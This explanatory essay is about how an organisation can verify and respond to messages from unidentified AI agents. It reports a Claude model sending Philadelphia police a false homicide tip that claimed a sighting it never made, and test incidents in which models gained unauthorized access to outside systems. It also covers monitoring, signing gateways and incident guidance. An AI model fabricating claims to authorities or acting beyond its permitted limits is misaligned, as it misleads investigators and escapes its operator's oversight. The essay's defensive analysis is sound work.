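A hoaxer can waste a lot of the utility's time. If 20 reports arrived each week and each took four hours to test, the work would occupy two full-time engineers. The utility can reasonably test reports without reproducible steps last, since an honest sender can work out the steps on a test copy.

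### Requests that have to wait

| What the sender asks for | What the officer can do before she knows who it is |
|---|---|
| Test a controller for the flaw | Go ahead, using a spare |
| Install the attached repair program | Leave it alone and get the fix from the maker |
| Pay a reward | Wait |
| Give the agent access to a controller or network | Wait |
| Name the engineer in charge of the pumps | Wait, and offer the public reporting page instead |
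| Follow urgent instructions | Wait, but consider precautions of the utility's own choosing |

The utility doesn't have to agree to any of these just because it has identified the operator. It would still want a signed permission, with limits, before it gave a known company's agent access to a controller.

An urgent warning is the hardest case, because waiting can be costly if it is true. Suppose the sender writes that somebody will open the valves tonight. Disconnecting the pumps from outside networks and having staff run them by hand would cost $2,000 for the night, while an attack would cost $1 million. If disconnecting would prevent the attack, it is worth doing when the chance of an attack is above 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.2 percent. The officer might well put the chance higher than that, even for an anonymous warning.

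This reasoning works only for precautions that do limited harm if the message is false. It doesn't justify installing the sender's program, which could itself be the million-dollar attack. Repeated hoaxes can also make a cheap precaution expensive. A false warning every night would cost the utility $730,000 a year, so the engineers would need to test the reported flaw quickly instead of repeating the precaution.

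### The false tip in Philadelphia

The tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 never reached an investigator. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that it had been marked as spam.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which is just over 30 words long. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. But the page contained no description of the killer. An investigator could have noticed this without knowing anything about the sender. That would have been a reason to ask questions but not to discard the tip, since a real witness might have heard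 a description elsewhere.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
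| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the September date. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and that officials met Anthropic's representatives.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. If Anthropic had called the police that day, they would have heard nine days sooner, but still 72 days after the model sent the tip.

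A signed web request could have saved far more time if the police website's software had checked the signature. Otherwise, the signature would have sat unnoticed in the spam folder with the tip. The software could have recognised Anthropic's key, put the tip in a separate queue for agents, and sent a receipt to the company's contact address. Anthropic could then have learned within a day that a test agent had written to the police. Signing could even have prevented the tip if Anthropic had blocked unsigned requests and used a signing service that refused to sign forms addressed to public authorities.

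A watermark or an attestation would have helped much less, since neither would by itself have given the police anyone to call.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the unintended actions into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for the Philadelphia tip, though its impact was minimal partly because a spam filter happened to catch it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

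### What operators owe the people their agents contact

Calling the company helps the officer only if somebody answers and can look up the message. An operator whose agents write to strangers should publish a contact address on its main website and have staff who can search its records. A sales line or an automated reply would not help an officer who must decide tonight whether to disconnect the pumps.

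For each message, the operator could store only the time, the destination, the task number and a hash of the text. Each record might take 200 bytes, so an operator that sent 10 million messages a day would add only 2 GB of records. It could confirm a message from its hash, but it would need the task's full log to explain why the agent sent it.

An operator that discovers a mistaken message should tell the recipient promptly, before finishing its own investigation. The first notice can be short and cover what the agent sent, when, to which address, and whom to call. The nine-day delay may have done little harm because the police had never read the tip, but it could have wasted a great deal of detectives' time if they had been looking for the person described. The operator should also telephone if an email gets no reply, since a notice can end up in a spam folder, as the tip did.

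### Why "this was not our agent" is hard to prove

A company needs to find just one matching record to show that its agent sent a message, but it needs records of everything its agents sent to show that none of them did.

Suppose the officer thinks the message is equally likely to have come from the company or from someone else. The company searches its records and finds nothing. If the records cover 95 percent of its agents' messages, the chance that the message came from the company drops from 50 percent to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5 percent. If they cover only 60 percent, the chance is still about 29 percent. If they cover 95 percent but the search overlooks one matching record in ten, the chance is about 13 percent.

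A company can miss incidents involving its own models even when it searches hard for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

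Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The wide search may not have been designed to catch a false tip, which is much less serious than a break-in.

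The duty officer's question is easier to answer because she has the exact text, and the company can search its records for it. But a search doesn't help if the records are missing the message. An agent may have run on a contractor's computer, or the company may have deleted old logs to protect its customers' privacy.

The company also has to be clear about what it is denying. If the two-person consultancy rents the company's model, the company can truthfully say it didn't operate the agent, even though its model wrote every word. The company may have a record of the model's answer but not of where the consultancy's software sent it.

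A company has a reason to deny sending a message that caused damage. It can make its denials more credible by sending all its agents' traffic through one gateway that signs and logs each message. A message without a signature is then less likely to be the company's, as long as no agent can reach the internet any other way. Publishing a hash of each day's log would also make it hard to remove an entry later without anyone noticing, though it wouldn't show that the log was complete when the hash was published.

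### Official guidance and the people outside it

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations whose agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence" (SI) agents, but their definition describes what most people would call AI agents.

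An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit. The examples include unauthorized communication with outsiders, so the Philadelphia tip seems to fit, although one could argue that a tip nobody read wasn't significant.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. If hidden instructions on a web page hijack an agent, the agencies treat its resulting actions as instructed, so they aren't primarily a control incident. This distinction helps an operator, which has to find and fix the cause. The utility usually can't tell the difference, because a false report looks the same whether the agent malfunctioned or was hijacked.

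Several of the practices would help people in the officer's position. The agencies advise operators to give agents clear limits, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". This is slightly overstated, because the agencies tell operators to listen to affected outsiders and coordinate with them. But the practices are voluntary and addressed to operators, so someone who receives a harmful message depends on an operator that may not follow the guidance, or that nobody can identify.

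Other guidance covers part of the gap. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had issued advice for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks. The advice should help a utility with an intruder in its network, but the officer first has to work out whether an unexplained message is part of an attack.

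NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists future work, including updating the agency's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The Philadelphia police did not belong to any of these groups when the tip arrived, and neither does a water utility that receives a message from a stranger's agent.
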